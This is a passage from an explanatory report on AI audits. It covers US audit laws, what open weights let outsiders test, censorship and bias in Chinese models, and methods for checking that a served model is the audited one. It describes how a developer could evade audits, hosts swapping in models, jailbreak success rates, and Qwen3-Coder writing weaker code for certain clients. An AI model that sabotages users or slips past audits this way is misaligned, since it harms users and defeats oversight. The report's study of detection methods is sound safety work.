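The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and must send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns permit. The Illinois General Assembly applied the same rules to the copies that officials can request, so the state may have to judge a developer's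 compliance without seeing the auditor's full report.

A bad report doesn't itself lead to a fine, but it may give the attorney general evidence that a company broke its own framework. The penalty for that is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and the same limits apply to a company that skips its audit. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue and may be less than the price of an AAL-2 audit. Most developers would probably worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

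California is setting up a system for designating AI auditors but has not required anyone to use them. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the law's text, the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". These organisations may charge the companies they assess market rates, but not fees that depend on the result. Each must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and funding. The agency must also decide when to suspend an organisation or end its designation, for instance over conflicts of interest or false statements in an audit report.

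The law leaves the choice of standards largely open. An earlier version, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have created a commission to write minimum standards and more demanding safety standards, but the legislature dropped the commission. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the result a voluntary, flexible framework.

The companion law, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), concerns audits of the internal controls that AI companies need to comply with California law. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell such audits. They may not audit their own work, and they must avoid any business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. That is broader than the Illinois rule and would seem to cover a case like Accenture's. The auditor's report must also list anything within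 its scope that the auditor didn't assess and any important evidence the auditor couldn't get, which would help a reader judge how thorough the audit was. But the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the client.

The cooling-off rule became weaker as the bill progressed. Earlier versions barred an auditor from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals only from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit. It also requires people who had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit to wait 12 months before auditing it.

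Registration is also a modest form of accreditation, since an auditor must describe its standards and procedures but doesn't have to pass a test of competence. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft as premature because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, and she warned that a registry without them would "breed distrust". The final law lets the state remove auditors for violations, but officials will find it hard to show that an audit was poor until there are accepted standards.

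### The FRONTIER Act and the White House Accord

Of the five, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would change auditors' incentives most directly. The Commerce Department would license organisations to assess the safety practices of the largest developers, those that have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding sources. Commerce would presumably have to decide whether free use of a developer's models, which METR receives, counts against an applicant.

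Under the bill, an organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophic risk. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This raises *L*, what an assessor loses by being lenient, and rewards assessors for reporting problems in writing. It might also encourage them to list every conceivable defect to protect themselves. The bill defines protection as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and that judgement is far harder to re-check than a measurement of chimney emissions.

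Smaller developers above a lower threshold would need only a yearly compliance audit, from an auditor they choose. Co-sponsor Scott Franklin defended the bill's focus on a handful of companies as a way to spare start-ups unnecessary red tape, in a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, who introduced the bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July and lists no later action.

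The White House Accord commits companies to much less. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator and to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions. NPR described these steps as voluntary and the document as a signal that no government regulation would follow for now. A company that keeps its promise by choosing a lenient evaluator faces no obvious consequence, although journalists and investors can ask about the promise because it is public.

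The three sets of rules aimed specifically at frontier developers would probably not catch an assistant that slants one answer in a thousand in its developer's favour. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act concern risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Accord's wording on human intentions is broader, but it probably doesn't cover a slant that the developer intended.

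### Whether an audit becomes a legal shield

When people injured by an AI system sue its developer, the developer may cite a favourable audit as proof that it took reasonable care. If courts gave great weight to the auditor's official accreditation, the audit could protect the company more than the public. Lenient auditors would also become more valuable to developers, who would be buying legal protection as well as a good report.

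Under an older version of SB 813, certification could have created a legal presumption that helped protect developers in civil cases, according to LegiPlex's unsigned summary, *California Senate Bill SB813*. The argument for such a benefit is that developers have little reason to volunteer for an expensive audit without one. But if the benefit is large and standards are weak, developers have a strong reason to seek the easiest certificate available.

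The final law is more cautious. According to GovBuddy, an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can show the court a favorable audit, but the injured person can still argue that the auditor saw too little or tested the wrong model. A critical audit could also help the injured person, if they can obtain it.

The Illinois General Assembly gave audited developers no general immunity and left their duties under other laws in place. But its ban on misleading safety statements exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer could cite an audit that found no problems as its reason for believing a statement. That defence would be fair if the auditor had examined the matter thoroughly. If the developer's restrictions had prevented a thorough audit, the court would need to see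 those restrictions as well as the auditor's conclusion.

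## What published weights and checkpoints let outsiders learn

An auditor needs the developer, or a law like the one in Illinois, to get access to a model. Outsiders can examine published weights without asking anyone, but how much they learn depends on what else the developer has published.

### Five things a developer can publish

A full model release has five parts, and a developer can publish some and withhold the rest. People often call a model "open" as long as they can download it.

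| Part | What it lets an outsider do |
|---|---|
| Final weights | Run the finished model, read its internal states and train it further |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Find out when in training a behaviour appeared |
| Training code | See how the developer trained the model and, with the data and enough computing power, try to repeat it |
| Training data | Search for the examples that may have caused a behaviour |
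| A licence that permits use and study | Do all this lawfully, and perhaps share a modified copy |

In 2026 the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI released the weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The French company Mistral also publishes the weights of some of its models. Moonshot used a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so researchers have to read its terms before they share a modified version.

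Training data is much harder to get than weights. The model card in NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* lists even the amount of training text as "Undisclosed". In Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek says it trained an earlier model, V3-Base, on web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. This admission is useful, but outsiders cannot search the data for a particular document.

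A few developers publish everything. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, makes the OLMo models. Its paper *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) argues that final weights alone can't support many kinds of research into how models behave. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that Ai2 released every stage, checkpoint and piece of training data for OLMo 3, and it also counts Marin and Apertus as fully open. Apertus comes from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre, and *Apertus* (2025) acknowledges a grant from the centre.

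The models that outsiders can study most completely are much smaller than the leading open-weight models and may not behave the same way. OLMo 3's largest version has 32 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion.

### Testing without the developer

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) about three weeks after the model came out. CAISI says its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own servers instead of using Z.ai's service. To check that they had set the model up properly, they reproduced two of the scores Z.ai had reported. Settings matter even with identical weights, since GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on the mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

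Testers without a model's weights depend on the developer's hosting, which can limit the tests they run. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined Kimi K3 in July, before Moonshot had released its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based on one benchmark of 41 tasks and has a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models.

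Public weights also prevent any single tester from deciding what the public learns. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI had tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months. By the time CAISI published an evaluation covering R1 in September 2025, academics had published several studies of the model.

An outsider who runs the weights can also test the model without the company's filters. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) sent 646 politically sensitive prompts to R1 through DeepSeek's API. The service sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer, so the researchers couldn't tell what the model would have written. Someone running the weights would have seen the answer but learned nothing about the filter, which is part of the system DeepSeek's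 customers use. For the same reason, CAISI warns that tests of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services might give different results from its tests of the weights.

Weights also let researchers read a model's internal states. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) reports that when a 70-billion-parameter version was about to refuse, it often ended its reasoning immediately. To measure how close the model came to refusing, even when it went on to answer, the researchers compared the scores it gave to "Sorry" and "Okay" as possible first words. Predictions of refusal based on missing reasoning were right only 60% of the time. When the researchers cut the reasoning short on 100 harmless questions, the model refused just 3.

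Anyone with the weights can also change the model and see what happens. Researchers were able to plant faults in Llama and Qwen for the auditing games because Meta and Alibaba had published the weights.

### Finding when a behaviour appeared

Researchers can test a model's checkpoints in sequence to see when it acquired a skill or a bias. The research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a suite of models for this kind of work, in 2023. The models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and each has 144 intermediate checkpoints. The paper *Pythia* (2023) explains that all the models were trained on the same data in the same order, so researchers can link each checkpoint to the exact text used in training up to that point.

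The first OLMo release went further, with more than 500 checkpoints saved 1,000 training steps apart. According to *OLMo* (2024), Ai2 also published tools that show which data the model saw at each step. If the finished model has a bias that the first checkpoint lacks, a researcher can test the middle checkpoint to find which half of training introduced the bias, then keep halving the range. About nine tests place the change within 1,000 steps, and the researcher can then read the text from those steps. This method depends on the bias having appeared once and stayed. If it grew slowly or came and went, the researcher has to test many more checkpoints.

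Researchers often test a selection of checkpoints from across training. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) used 18 from each of eight Pythia models to study how models learn to repeat words from earlier in a text. Most of the 18 came from early in training, and the last two were 43,000 steps apart. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) sampled about 20 checkpoints from each of nine models, including OLMo 3 and Pythia, to study the order in which skills appear.

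The later stages of training often shape an assistant's manners and opinions more than the initial stage does. Ai2 publishes checkpoints of OLMo 3 from after its initial training, after training on sample answers, and after training on people's or models' preferences between answers, along with the finished model. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) used series like this to study whether models reply in the user's own variety of a language. Checkpoints from before and after the April 2025 update to GPT-4o would have helped settle what made ChatGPT so flattering. Outsiders could have run both under the same system prompt, and if only the later one flattered users, they would have known that the training was responsible.

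*R1dacted* (2025) compares two published DeepSeek models, R1 and V3. V3 is a general-purpose model that DeepSeek released earlier and used in R1's training. The researchers collected 10,030 prompts that R1 tended to censor and gave them to V3. It gave one kind of censored response to 1,296 prompts (12.9%) and another kind to 48 (0.5%), mostly about the Tiananmen Square massacre. It answered the remaining 8,686 without either kind of censorship.

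If R1 had simply inherited its censorship from V3, V3 should have censored most of these prompts too. The result suggests that much of R1's censorship came from something DeepSeek did differently in training R1. But the researchers had chosen the prompts because R1 censored them, which exaggerates the gap. The test would have missed any prompts that V3 censors and R1 answers. A fairer comparison would use prompts chosen without looking at either model's answers. V3 and R1 are also separate releases rather than checkpoints from one training run, so nobody can search between them for the step where the change occurred.

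### What CAISI found in Chinese models

CAISI tests Chinese models because the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), published by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

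| Model | Ability | Safeguards and politics | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks | R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common method of attack, against 8% for American models; the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | NIST |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | Agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English | CAISI |
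| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind leading American models | No results given | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that involved developing an attack | CAISI |
| Kimi K3, before its weights came out | Completed a simulated attack on a company network in 1 of 10 attempts | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks | UK AISI and CAISI |

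The V4 Pro evaluation shows why independent tests are useful. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American ones released about two months earlier, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro solved 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 81%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

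Nobody else can repeat a private test, though, and CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the outcome. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates". Other evaluators can at least run their own tests on the same weights, as UK AISI did with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Small differences between scores deserve caution, because GLM-5.2 scored about 21% on one hacking benchmark in CAISI's July report and 24% in the joint assessment published two weeks later.

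Inspection can also reveal where a model came from. Rakuten AI 3.0, partly funded by a government programme, launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, the model's configuration files showed that Rakuten built it on DeepSeek V3.

### Political censorship in Chinese models

Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that harms the nation's image. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), looked for the effect on models' answers by putting 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five other models, each in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of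 the other models refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some Chinese models also gave made-up answers, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

Pan and Xu also considered whether Chinese models might refuse more because they learn from censored Chinese text. If so, asking in English should make a large difference. It made some difference, but much less than the gap between Chinese and other models. That gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models weren't just worse at answering. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the rules took effect. These results point towards regulation as the explanation, but Pan and Xu caution that their study can't establish the cause.

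Counting refusals can miss bias in the answers a model does give. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3 models tend to give positive information about anything related to China. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked newer models hundreds of questions and found that the recent Chinese ones, apart from DeepSeek's latest, rarely refused. Instead, they often endorsed official positions, but they could also be blunt. For example, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights.

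Chinese models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, and usually less favourable when Ozerov told them they were working for a US company. When he required yes-or-no answers, the results sometimes changed substantially, and the models reasoned more often about what response the tester expected. Testing in only one language and one format would have given a misleading picture.

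These studies mostly rely on models' answers, which outsiders can collect without the weights. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), from the news site anoni.net, describes an experiment that required them. The company Interpretic AI put Pan and Xu's questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese. Another model classified its answers to 98 of the 113 sensitive questions (87%) as censored. After Interpretic edited the weights, the count fell to 4. Since Interpretic changed only the weights, most of the censorship must have been in them and not in an outside filter. But the company publishes the modified model, didn't say which model classified the answers, and released no paper or code. Nobody else had replicated the result by 1 November.

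### What the weights can't explain

Anoni.net also describes a study by Hirundo, which sells evaluations and repairs of open-weight models. Hirundo asked Qwen3-Coder to write the same web service many times, changing only the sentence that named the client, and then ran standard attacks on the programs. At least one attack succeeded against 70% of the programs for an American defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the programs for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third for a neutral client.

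Hirundo says it can't tell from its study whether someone at Alibaba arranged this. A developer might have trained the model to sabotage certain clients, or the model might have picked up an association from ordinary text, and both would produce the same behaviour. The study also covered only one model and one task. Hirundo chose the task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks.

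The same problem arises with political slant. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, links governments' control of the media to what models learn from their training text. A model can therefore favour a government even if its developer never intended it to. Ozerov's results fit this account, since most of the American models he tested were also more favourable to China when he asked in Chinese. A researcher could search OLMo 3's training data for state media articles and look for a change in the model after it was trained on them, which isn't possible with Qwen's weights alone.

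Examining a model's internals more closely may not help, because the tools for doing so are still unreliable, as the auditing games showed. Cryptographers have also proved that, under standard assumptions, no efficient test can find certain planted behaviours.

Outsiders can learn even less from weights about how a company behaves. Z.ai reported no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on hacking, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. CAISI could supply the missing scores, but it couldn't learn from the weights whether Z.ai had kept its results private or never run such tests. Published weights also don't show whether the company uses a stronger model internally, who approved the release, or whether anyone objected.

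### Publishing the slanted assistant

Suppose the developer of the assistant that slants one relevant answer in a thousand published the final weights and a checkpoint from before the slant appeared. Outsiders could ask both versions the same questions and have graders mark the answers that looked slanted.

Say the graders wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 of the earlier checkpoint's answers as slanted, and so mark about 2 in 1,000 of the final model's. If each answered 10,000 questions, the graders would mark about 10 answers from the earlier checkpoint and 20 from the final model, a gap that chance could easily produce. With 100,000 questions each, they would mark about 100 and 200. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 17, so a gap of 100 would be convincing. Because 200,000 answers are too many to read by hand, an AI grader would have to do most of the marking, and it would have to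 be equally strict with both checkpoints.

The word scores can reveal a slant more quickly. If the model slants its answers purely at random, it has a small chance of doing so every time it answers a relevant question, even when the answer comes out fair. A researcher could write slanted product recommendations and calculate how likely each checkpoint was to produce them. If the final model was consistently far more likely to produce them than earlier checkpoints were, the researcher would have good evidence of a slant without waiting for a slanted answer to appear. The researcher would still have to guess roughly what a slanted answer looks like. Other changes in training could also make these texts more likely, so the researcher would need to test similar recommendations for rival products as a comparison.

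A developer that wanted to hide the slant would not publish the earlier checkpoint. It could publish training data with the relevant examples removed, and outsiders might have to retrain the model to discover that something was missing. It could also put the slant in the system prompt of its own service, where outsiders could not find it by examining the published weights.

Even if outsiders proved that the final model was slanted, they would still need access to the company's records and staff to find out whether the slant was deliberate.

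## Whether the model being served is the one that was examined

People who download a model's weights know which model they are testing, but people who use the same model through a company's service don't, because the company may have updated it, quantized it to save money, sent some requests to a cheaper model or changed the system prompt. An audit of a closed model can go out of date for the same reasons. Unless somebody can match the service to the model the auditors or researchers examined, users can learn little from the findings about the answers they get.

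A mismatch can be accidental. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bugs went undetected for weeks.

Unannounced changes also seem to be common. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, the online addresses through which programs access companies' models. They sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the scores the model gave to possible first words of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. The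 method can't distinguish a new model from new software or hardware, so the 37 may include few actual changes of model.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A language model's output is partly random, so the same question can produce a different answer each time. One unexpected answer therefore doesn't prove that the service is running a different model, and a tester has to compare many answers from the service with many from the reference weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) make this comparison in *Model Equality Testing* using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

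The tester first chooses a kernel, *k*, which is a rule for scoring how alike two answers are. For a single prompt, the squared discrepancy is

MMD²(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2E[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

*P* is the distribution of answers from the reference weights, and *p* and *p*′ are two answers drawn from it independently. *Q*, *q* and *q*′ are defined the same way for the service, and E means the average over all such pairs. If both sources give each answer with the same probability, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. The result is positive if answers resemble others from their own source more than they resemble answers from the other source. With several prompts, the tester averages the results.

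Suppose a question can only be answered yes or no. The reference model answers yes with probability 0.6 and no with probability 0.4, while the service gives each answer with probability 0.5. The kernel is 1 if two answers match exactly and 0 otherwise.

- Two reference answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.
- Two service answers match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50.
- A reference answer and a service answer match with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50.

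The squared discrepancy is 0.52 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.02.

The tester doesn't know these probabilities and has to estimate the discrepancy from samples. Two samples of 10 answers from the same reference model would typically differ by about 22 percentage points in their share of yes answers by chance, which would hide the real difference of 10 points. The typical chance difference falls to about 7 points with 100 answers in each sample and about 2 points with 1,000. The tester needs about 400 answers from each source to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the real difference were half as large, the tester would need about four times as many answers.

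To find out how large a discrepancy chance would produce, the tester can repeatedly mix the two sets, split them at random and recalculate the discrepancy. If the original discrepancy is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

Exact matching works badly for longer answers because two of them are almost never identical. Gao and colleagues instead counted the positions at which two answers had the same token or character. They had models continue snippets of Wikipedia articles, using 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each. Their test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting models that they had either compressed by quantization or watermarked, so that the text carried a hidden pattern that could identify it later. The test was much worse at detecting the milder compression from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

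### Eleven of 31 services differed

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven of the endpoints gave answers that were not consistent with Meta's weights at either full or 16-bit precision.

Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The endpoints of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test. Percy Liang, one of the paper's three authors, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that the company didn't know of the results before publication.

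The test can't show why an endpoint differs or whether its answers are worse. On a set of programming problems, services that were further apart tended to differ more in accuracy, but the relationship was moderate.

### Partial swaps and honest differences

A company could also save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test designed to detect this. For each prompt, the tester gets one answer from the service and many from a local copy of the weights, then scores each answer by how highly the local model ranks its words. If the service runs the same model, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local scores. The test works with ordinary user questions, so it is harder for a company to recognise them as a test and treat them differently.

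Honest hosts make substitution harder to detect because they run the same model with different settings. They may penalise repetition, add a default system prompt or change the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, set the alarm threshold high enough to tolerate such differences. At that threshold, adapted versions of Gao's and Zhu's tests never detected a service that answered 10% of 200 requests with another model.

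TokenRhythm's method measures how surprising each answer is to the claimed model, adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the answers that remain very surprising. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of tests on any of 26 honest endpoints. It detected nothing in one setting, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model family. TokenRhythm adapted the rival tests itself, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. Whatever the ranking, any test that tolerates differences between honest endpoints will also miss some substitutions.

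### Closed models and resellers

The Gao, Zhu and TokenRhythm tests work best when the tester has the weights. Outsiders without the weights can still compare a service's current behaviour with its past behaviour. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts at which two possible first words are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can then alter which is more likely. They tried the method on 131 endpoints and found suitable prompts for most of them. The method can show only that a service has changed since the first measurement. To link the service to an audit, the auditor would have to take that first measurement on the audited model.

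Outsiders can also compare a reseller with the official service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of these resellers, and 11 failed a check that identifies models from their answers to set questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google, but the resellers' versions answered only about 37% correctly. Zhang and colleagues caution that such evidence can't prove which model gave the answers or whether the reseller meant to deceive. Even so, a safety study that used one of these services may describe the wrong model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) estimates what share of a reseller's requests go to a model other than the one advertised.

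### Moonshot's checks on other hosts

Developers of open-weight models have their own reason to check hosts, because users may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes how Moonshot received frequent reports of odd test scores after it released Kimi K2 Thinking. Many of these came from wrong settings. Moonshot then compared its own service with other hosts and found "widespread" differences.

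Moonshot responded by releasing the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a set of six checks, alongside Kimi K2.6. The checks cover settings, reading text in images, understanding images, long mathematical answers, tool use and programming. Long answers can expose damage from quantization that short tests miss. To check tool use, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the tester sends the host Moonshot's own prompts and compares the host's tool calls with those from the official service.

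Such errors can easily happen without intent to cheat. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* is an engineer's account of running Kimi K2 on vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. Tool use was broken at first, although the service run by Moonshot, the model's developer, had made 1,286 tool calls in the same test without a formatting error.

Moonshot's checks measure whether a host performs as well as Moonshot does. A host could pass with slightly different weights. The checks also can't show whether Moonshot itself serves the weights it published, because they use its own service as the standard. An outsider could test this by comparing Moonshot's service with the downloaded weights.

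| Check | What the tester compares the service with | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from published weights | Under $1 per audit |
| *API-TAIL* | The published model's word scores | Under $0.16 in fees, plus two to eight minutes on one GPU |
| Hourly word scores, Chauvin and colleagues | The same service at an earlier time | About $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices |
| Kimi Vendor Verifier | Moonshot's own service | About 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each |

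The hourly method is the cheapest, but only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned the scores it requires.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

Statistical tests can show that the model being served is probably the one that was examined, but they can't prove it. If the company cooperates, some specialised chips can provide stronger evidence through attestation, a signed statement of what software they are running.

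The auditor calculates a hash of the examined weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number in them, and publishes it in the audit report. As in AVERI's test of a Gemini model, the company then loads its model into a secure enclave, which its own administrators can't normally read or change. Software in the enclave calculates the hash of the loaded weights, and the chip signs the result with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. Before sending a request, the user's program checks the signature and compares the hash with the one in the report.

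Hardware attestation works for closed models because the hash doesn't reveal the weights. It also needs much less extra computing than a cryptographic proof, since the chip runs the model normally and adds only encryption and checks. The larger costs are likely to be buying suitable chips, moving the service onto them, and repeating the audit or comparison whenever the weights change. Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of its design. They also need a signature tied to each answer, because otherwise the company could attest one machine and send their requests to another.

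### Cryptographic proof

A cryptographic proof doesn't require users to trust a chip. The company publishes a commitment, a code that binds it to one set of weights without revealing them. For each answer, it then computes a proof that those weights produced the answer from the user's prompt. Anyone can check the proof, and if the proof is zero-knowledge, the weights stay secret.

Producing the proof takes the most computation. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. zkLLM, a 2024 system for language models, needed several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, and each proof was about 200 kilobytes. In December 2025, Chauvin and colleagues still considered this far too much computation for a busy service. Newer systems may be faster, but many leading models are also much larger.

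A company could prove a random sample of answers instead. Users already have the answers, so the company can't change them once an auditor picks which ones to check. If another model wrote 10% of the answers, 30 random checks would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one of those. At five minutes per proof, the 30 proofs would take two and a half hours of computing. The company would have to store the prompt, the settings and the random choices behind every answer, which raises privacy problems.

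Checks that need less computation give up some of this certainty or secrecy. In TOPLOC, the provider supplies a compact record of the model's calculations, which a checker with the weights can compare with a fresh run. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts tests of whole distributions with checks in which both sides share the sampling seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. A rerun with the same seed and weights should give nearly the same answer, since numerical differences between machines are small.

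### What a perfect match leaves open

Even if every answer came with a valid proof that the audited weights had produced it, the company could change the system prompt, as xAI did overnight with Grok. If the company included the prompt in the attestation or commitment, users would know it was the one the auditor had read. Statistical tests help less, because a test that accepts honest hosts' default prompts may also accept a prompt that biases the answers.

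The company could also change the filters or connect new tools. A model that could only write text during the audit might now be able to send emails or run code, and the proof would still be valid.

A proof that users are getting the audited model would not reveal a fault the auditor missed. If the audited model already slanted one relevant answer in a thousand towards its developer, it would still pass the check. The developer might instead keep the audited weights clean and send one relevant request in a thousand to a second, slanted model. Requiring proofs for 30 relevant answers picked at random would have only about a 3% chance of exposing this substitution, while requiring a proof for every answer would expose it the first time the second model was used.

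None of these methods can reveal a model that the company uses only internally. Outsiders have no answers from it to compare, and the company has no reason to publish its hash.

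## The arguments for and against releasing weights

Published weights give outsiders a fixed copy to compare with a company's service. But people who want to misuse the model can get the same copy, and the developer can't take it back. The dispute over whether the benefit justifies these risks predates the current models. For example, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) examined the risks and benefits of release, along with other ways to get the same benefits.

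### The case for release

Supporters argue that releasing weights lets more people examine a model. Developers choose the testers they invite and set the terms, but researchers can study published weights without an invitation. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) points out that wider scrutiny of earlier technologies, including by the groups they harmed most, revealed problems the developers had missed. Researchers can also repeat each other's experiments, which they can't do once a company has retired a closed model.

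Publishing weights doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine them, as Kapoor and colleagues concede. A bigger problem is that the developer of an open model can't fix it for all users at once, as a company can with a closed one. It can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), also warns that attackers who study open weights may find flaws that exist in similar closed models. Supporters can reply that defenders can repair their own copies without waiting for the developer. That helps organisations with skilled staff, but many businesses that build on open models have no such staff.

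Another argument for releasing weights is that users can keep a version the developer can't change. If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, people who disliked the flattering update of April 2025 could have stayed with the previous version. If a developer secretly biased an update in its own favour, customers running the older copy would avoid the bias, even if nobody discovered it. A hospital can also run the model on its own computers and keep patients' records there.

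Few people can run a leading model themselves. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the minimum for that Z.ai model at 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can handle. Most users would need a hosting company, and hosts don't always serve the model they advertise. Smaller models are easier to run; OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, runs on 16 gigabytes of memory. Users of a large open-weight model can at least change hosts, which they couldn't do if only the developer had the weights.

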